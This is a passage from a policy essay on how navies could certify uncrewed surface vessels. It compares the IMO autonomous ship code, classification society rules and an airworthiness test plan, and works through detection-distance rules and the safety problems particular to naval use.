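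Officials must also be able to reduce the permission granted by a staged licence. After the two California accidents, an official could have limited the boats to operating one at a time until engineers found the cause. This works only if the licence specifies in advance which kinds of event trigger a reduction. Otherwise, a commander who has come to depend on the vessels will argue each time that the event was not serious enough.

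### What fielding teaches, and who gets to learn it

In *Prototype Warfare*, published in The Maritime Executive in November 2026, Josh Richards argues that the Navy gives too little weight to learning through use. A 2,500-mile voyage demonstrates an engineering capability, but operating the same vessel repeatedly beside destroyers, supply ships and Marines shows how commanders can use it when communications are poor and which assumptions in its specification were wrong.

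The record so far supports him. The AACUS helicopter's scripted flights did not reveal that its obstacle rule would keep it from landing among desert shrubs. The problem appeared on the first flight with an uncleared landing zone. A test plan can cover only problems that somebody has thought of. Waiting for a complete standard would also leave the people writing it with little experience to draw on.

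However, learning through use is a much stronger reason to operate a few vessels under close watch than to order 30. Once the Navy has bought a fleet, trained its squadrons and planned operations around it, an official who wants to withdraw permission has to take away something commanders are using. The Navy's interim flight clearances reduce this problem somewhat, because their conditions make routine use awkward and give the programme a reason to seek permanent clearance. The published terms of the production agreements create no comparable incentive. The vessels must still pass whatever endurance demonstration Congress requires before delivery, but that concerns their machinery.

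On 23 September, before it announced the first orders, the Navy issued a call for a second phase of the marketplace to broaden the range of vessels on offer. Richards reports that the Navy's acquisition executive wants to repeat the marketplace and eventually extend it to other classes. If each round uses a similar short sea test, that test could become the standard by habit, without anyone having decided that it is good enough.

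Other engineers can learn from the evidence only if they see it. The Navy has announced the subjects of its sea tests and the winners, but a rival developer, a British regulator or a university researcher also needs to know which encounters went badly. Companies competing for production orders have little reason to publish that. The Navy has also stayed silent about the July collision, so the next team to connect one firm's boat to another's software may have to discover the fault again.

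Full disclosure would also help an enemy, who could use a list of situations that confuse a warship to plan attacks on it. This reason for secrecy is weaker for failures such as a boat starting its engine while under tow. The Navy could also share difficult encounters within a closed group of its own suppliers. The six companies that completed the sea tests can't simply add up their clean encounters, because a good record for one firm's software is little evidence that another's is safe. But a recording of a crossing that one vessel handled badly can be turned into a simulated test for the other five companies' software and every later version of it.

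## Civil codes, classification rules and military drafts that could become the standard

A navy could borrow from existing rules rather than let a short sea test become its standard by habit. The IMO adopted its code for autonomous merchant ships in May 2026. Classification societies have their own rules for uncrewed vessels, and American airworthiness engineers have worked on a test plan for aircraft that use machine learning. How useful these documents are to a certifying official depends on whether they cover naval vessels, allow operation with nobody able to intervene, and contain limits that a tester can measure, and on who will accept the resulting certificate.

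### How the IMO code works

The code supplements SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, and applies to cargo ships. It is goal-based, so its text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets out the results a ship should achieve and mostly leaves the developer to show how the ship achieves them. Each chapter on a ship's functions has a goal, functional requirements that support it and, in many cases, "expected performances" that support the requirements.

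The goal of the navigation chapter is safe navigation. One of its functional requirements is that the navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness". To do this, the system should continuously monitor the information it needs, analyse the situation, predict how it will develop and make its analysis accessible. These requirements do not specify how far away the system should detect a fishing boat. The requirement on avoiding collisions is similarly vague, since changes of course and speed should be "timely".

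The developer supplies the detail in an "operational envelope", which is similar to a clearance envelope. It describes where the ship may operate, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks belong to people and which to software. Each system also has its own, narrower limits. If thick fog makes a ship's cameras useless but its radar still gives an adequate picture, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If the radar then fails too and the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a "fallback state" that engineers defined beforehand, such as stopping or anchoring. Contingency plans cover anything worse. One example limit in the code's template is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, with the developer proposing the value of X.

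The approval process may be the most useful part for a navy. The developer and the flag state (the country whose flag the ship flies) should agree on the evaluation criteria and a plan for testing against them. The flag state approves the plan before the main tests begin. This would address one of the strongest complaints from the team behind the Royal Navy's Autonomous Pacific 24, that it had to satisfy regulators who had no fixed criteria. Simulation can support the case for approval but should not replace full-scale testing.

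During the tests, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a stated period and area, much like an interim flight clearance. The full certificate comes with a record of the approved concept of operations, the division of tasks between people and software, and any departures from existing rules. Each remote control centre needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates.

The code also partly addresses updates. A ship should have an additional survey after major modifications, which can include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. If an assumption behind the approval changes, the developer should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. The code's example is a control centre that was approved to handle one ship and takes on a second, which might involve no new software. The code is less helpful when a neural network is retrained,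 because someone still has to decide whether the retraining counts as a major modification.

### The person the code keeps

The human master, who keeps overall responsibility for the ship, must also have the means to intervene when necessary. The override should be simple, work independently of the systems it controls and take effect immediately. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and should have ample time to understand the situation first. The navigation system should not use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

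Under these provisions, losing contact with the ship is a problem to recover from. If a security incident cuts the link, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until somebody restores secure communications. The US Navy's 2025 request for designs instead called for a vessel that would continue its mission safely after losing contact. A flag state might find some flexibility in the words "when necessary", and the code allows different connectivity requirements for different phases of a voyage. But a ship designed to make its own decisions for weeks without contact would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that a master be able to step in.

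The code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), it covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 that would take effect in 2032. The resolution that adopted the code invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

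Before then, governments will submit data from ships that use the code, and the IMO will use it to identify where the code may need amending. The road map includes a shared template, a data repository and summary reports. This could eventually supply some of the missing numbers, and it is a more open way of learning from experience than the US Navy's competition. However, much of the early data may come from easy conditions. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The industry widely regards this as the most realistic form of autonomous shipping in the near term.

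### What the American Bureau of Shipping now covers

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, comes closer to what a navy needs because its rules cover government vessels. But in October 2024 it still had no general rules for a vessel with nobody aboard. Its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) covered individual functions such as navigation and left fully autonomous and unmanned vessels to case-by-case review.

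A vessel that met those requirements received a notation, a short code that shows which functions are autonomous and who supervises them. AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), for example, means that navigation is autonomous and that operators aboard and elsewhere supervise it periodically. ABS bases a function's risk category on the level of supervision and the consequences of a failure. The US military's system safety standard grades software in much the same way, so a developer could probably reuse part of the analysis.

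In 2025, ABS applied these requirements under its naval rules to the Surveyor, a 20-metre uncrewed vessel made by Saildrone, and announced the classification that August (ABS, 2025). The notation reported by Janes follows ABS's rules for light warships, patrol vessels and high-speed naval vessels, and lists four autonomous functions. It also includes the code RO3, which denotes a level of supervision by a remote operator. The Surveyor shows that a classification society can certify an uncrewed vessel under naval rules, though in this case a remote operator still supervises it.

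ABS has since published requirements specifically for USVs. *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 2 December that they apply to commercial and government vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate with no crew or passengers. The rules include safety objectives and functional requirements for the structure, machinery, onboard systems, autonomous and remote control functions, and fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels under 24 metres can choose between classification and certification by an independent third party.

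Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight. DARPA's 180-foot Defiant is too long for the third-party option but could be eligible for classification if it measures under 500 gross tons. The ABS requirements stop at roughly the size where the IMO code normally begins, so together they cover a wide range of vessels.

The new requirements should make it easier for an official to assess a USV's machinery and fallback arrangements. A USV needs some that a crewed ship does not, because nobody is aboard to restart a pump or put out a fire, and the official can now check them against a published set of goals. Judging the vessel's decisions is harder. In August 2026, ABS's vice president for technology, Kei (2026), wrote in *MASS Momentum* that there is no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation and that traditional testing cannot capture every scenario a vessel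 may meet. Kei suggested standardised virtual tests. If two vessels faced the same simulated encounters, an official could compare them directly, which is not possible when each is demonstrated separately against different goals.

### Approval in principle

DNV, another classification society, has rules known as AROS for autonomous and remotely operated ships. In November 2026, ST Engineering announced that its AUTONOMAST kit, which converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones, had received "approval in principle" under the AROS rules. The company called this a world first.

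DNV's assessment of AUTONOMAST covered navigation and safety functions, including how people work with the system and supervise it remotely, and how it handles faults and fallback. Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, explains that the approval confirms that the design is feasible and faces no significant technical barrier. It does not approve a particular vessel or permit every kind of mission.

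The distinction matters a good deal for a kit. ST Engineering has put AUTONOMAST into vessels ranging from 15-metre boats to ships that carry vehicles. The same command to turn produces a very different path in each, and a camera mounted high enough on one may have its view blocked on another. An approval in principle means the design is worth pursuing, but a navy still needs the detailed design for its own vessel, tests of the installed equipment and a decision about where the vessel may go.

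ST Engineering also had more than 10,000 hours of operating experience in the crowded Singapore Straits by 2024. If the vessels made no serious errors in that time, and all the hours came from the same software in comparable vessels, they would support a rate of no more than about one serious error in 3,300 hours. The announcement does not establish that there were no serious errors. These hours would still be better evidence than the same number in empty ocean.

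Lloyd's Register is applying a goal-based code to a naval submersible, BAE Systems' Herne. It expects Herne to be the first extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle certified under the code, which it also used for the Autonomous Pacific 24. The code states what Herne must achieve, and Lloyd's Register's existing rules for submersibles supply detailed technical solutions. This combination is sensible for a pressure hull because engineers have long experience of what makes one safe. The vehicle's control software is going through a separate assessment.

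Herne could also be a harder test of autonomy than any surface vessel. Ordinary radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle may spend long periods with nobody able to guide it. It also cannot navigate by radar or cameras. But it will meet far less traffic at depth than a surface ship does, so a certificate for Herne would not show that software can handle a busy strait.

### The aircraft engineers' test plan

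American military airworthiness engineers formed the National Airworthiness Council's AI working group in 2021. The group endorsed the framework for refuelling an uncrewed aircraft from a tanker. *The National Airworthiness Council artificial intelligence working group (NACAIWG) summit proceedings 2022* (Parry, Costello and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's second summit, held in June 2022. The participants wanted to agree on a test plan for collecting the artifacts that naval airworthiness authorities would need to assess the risk of a system that uses machine learning.

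This aim was more modest than writing a standard, and probably more achievable. A test plan helps one authority understand how much risk it would accept for one system, whereas a standard would have to define what result is good enough for every programme.

Later work stayed close to the refuelling task. The University of Maryland's *Donald "Bucket" Costello III* lists a 2023 talk on standards and methods of compliance for uncrewed refuelling, and a 2024 paper that used flight test data to evaluate a neural network trained on laboratory images. The Naval Academy sponsored a summit on the refuelling network in February 2024, and that October Costello and a colleague presented a development process for it to the US Army's airworthiness AI working group. The method was therefore spreading between services, at least as a worked example.

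New criteria in *MIL-HDBK-516* would spread it much further, and could eventually reach the European authorities that align their own criteria with the handbook. But the announcement of the May 2026 version mentioned neither autonomy nor the working group.

### What each document offers a navy

| Document | Covers naval systems? | Allows operation with nobody able to intervene? | Measurable limits on the machine's decisions? | Who accepts the result? |
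|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code | No | No, the master must have the means to intervene | Few; the developer and flag state agree on criteria | The flag state, which issues the certificate or recognises a body to do so |
| ABS requirements for USVs | Yes, for government vessels under 500 gross tons | Allows nobody aboard; covers autonomous and remote control functions | Goal-based; the reported terms include no figures | ABS for classification; a navy decides how much weight to give it |
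| DNV's AROS rules | DNV has assessed a kit sold for naval use | The assessed design includes remote supervision | The announcement gives none | DNV for the design; a navy for each vessel and mission |
| Lloyd's Register's code | Yes, for some naval craft | Covers autonomous craft but requires an independent emergency control | Set separately in each project's plan | Lloyd's Register; the UK Naval Authority needs further evidence |
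| Airworthiness working group's test plan | Yes, for naval aircraft | The refuelling framework began with nobody in or on the loop | Meant to gather evidence for a risk assessment | The naval airworthiness authority |

Costello and Xu found in 2023 that the US Navy had no approved process for such a vessel. That finding now needs some qualification, because a company building a supervised USV can follow a recognised sequence from concept to certificate, and a classification society can check much of the vessel. A navy could adopt that sequence now, even from a code that excludes its ships.

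The IMO code offers no path to operating a ship when nobody can intervene, because one of its principles is that a person stays in charge. The classification societies allow more freedom, but their certificates do not oblige a navy to accept the vessel's decisions. For aircraft, the test plan starts from the right problem but covers only a narrow task.

### A required detection distance

A prescriptive rule, unlike a goal-based one, specifies the solution a vessel must use or the figure it must meet. Under ABS (2026), conventional designs should comply with the prescriptive requirements, and those that do need not separately show that they meet the goals. New technology can use the goal-based route. This arrangement works well when the prescriptive figures rest on decades of experience, but nobody has that experience with autonomous lookouts.

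Suppose a prescriptive rule required every USV to detect a fishing boat at 2 nautical miles. Developers would know what to build, and testers could count how often a vessel succeeded. But the right distance depends on speed. Suppose also that a USV needs four minutes after detection to recognise the boat, choose a manoeuvre and get clear, and that the boat is approaching at 10 knots.

| Speed of the USV | Closing speed | Distance closed in four minutes | Effect of a 2-mile rule |
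|---|---|---|---|
| 6 knots | 16 knots | 1.1 miles | Demands nearly twice the distance needed |
| 40 knots | 50 knots | 3.3 miles | Passes a vessel that would have only 2.4 minutes to respond |

A goal-based rule, such as "detect other vessels early enough to avoid them", fits both USVs. But the developer of the fast one might argue that 2 miles is early enough, and the official would have no figure in the rule to cite in response.

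A rule could instead fix the calculation and let the distance vary. The detection distance would have to be at least the highest closing speed allowed in the envelope times the response time measured in trials. If fog cut the detection distance to 1 mile, the USV in this example could allow a closing speed of no more than 15 knots. With the fishing boat still making 10 knots, the USV would have to slow to 5 knots. The rule would also set a numerical value for the "safe speed" that the COLREGs require.

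The rule would also need a reliability figure, such as no more than one miss in 100. Showing that would take 299 independent trials without a miss. The trials would have to include rain, glare and small wooden boats if the envelope included them. A British official could also compare the result with the Naval Authority's existing benchmark, a human lookout.

General wording is still valuable for hazards that nobody listed, such as the drone boat engine that started under tow in June 2025 and capsized the support boat. The IMO code has a specific provision against machinery starting autonomously or remotely, but it applies while authorised people are aboard operating or servicing the equipment. Read literally, it would not have protected the support boat's captain. The code's broader requirement that towing arrangements allow safe towing fits the accident much better, although it does not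 specify an engine lock. A naval standard would benefit from keeping the broad requirement and adding the lock.

### What a navy would have to add

Civil rules assume that other ships also want to avoid a collision, but an enemy may not. If a USV follows the COLREGs perfectly and always turns to starboard for a boat crossing from that side, a few small boats could approach in turn and drive it off course or into shallow water. A navy therefore needs to test the vessel against a human opponent who knows the rules and tries to exploit them, and the approved limits have to state when the vessel may stop giving way. That permission would be dangerous near fishing boats, so the safety case also has to show that the vessel can tell them from hostile boats.

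Combat can also cause several failures at once, as when a missile hit disables the radio, a sensor and part of the steering. The IMO code calls for the link to a control centre to survive a single failure, although it also says the risk assessment should consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system. The vessel's own weapons add hazards that civil certificates may leave out. Lloyd's Register's *Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017), for example, excludes the risks from cargo and mission-specific equipment. A navy would have to show separately that a fire cannot reach the missiles, and that the vessel is safe to bring into harbour with them aboard.

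Secrecy conflicts with some of the code's best provisions. Under the code, a ship should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions, and investigators should be able to obtain it. That record could show whether the software or the operator was at fault in a collision with a yacht, but an enemy who obtained it could learn how to deceive every vessel that runs the same software. A navy could encrypt the record and keep the key ashore, but it would also need to decide in advance which independent investigators may read the record.

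A vessel that hides by switching off its radar and no longer broadcasting its position detects less and gives other ships less warning. A certificate based on trials with every sensor switched on would be poor evidence that the vessel can travel safely this way at night. The official could require a lower speed and wider passing distances while the vessel is hiding, or allow it to hide only in areas with little civilian traffic.

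An enemy could keep a vessel in the code's fallback state by jamming its communications, so a navy would need an approved mode for operating without contact, with its own area, time limit and permitted tasks. For example, an unarmed vessel might continue a survey for 48 hours and then return by a preplanned route. The official would judge that mode on trials in which nobody could intervene, because results from supervised trials would include the supervisor's corrections. The vessel would also have to detect jammed or falsified satellite positioning signals.

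The rules on boarding are probably the least developed. The IMO code calls for means of detecting intruders, physical attacks and cyber intrusion, but detection is of limited use if the nearest friendly ship is a day away. A navy would have to decide whether the vessel should lock its compartments, disable its engines, erase its encryption keys or sink itself, and what evidence of an attack the vessel needs before it does anything irreversible. Any device that by itself selected boarders as targets and used force on them would also need the Pentagon's separate weapons review.

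The people climbing aboard might be shipwreck survivors rather than attackers. Under the code's rescue provisions, survivors should be able to use the rescue equipment without a crew's help, and the ship should accommodate them safely until they can reach land. A vessel that locks its doors and floods its compartments when someone boards could kill them. Its designers could provide a shelter separate from the controls and weapons, so that protecting the vessel's secrets doesn't depend on first identifying who has boarded.
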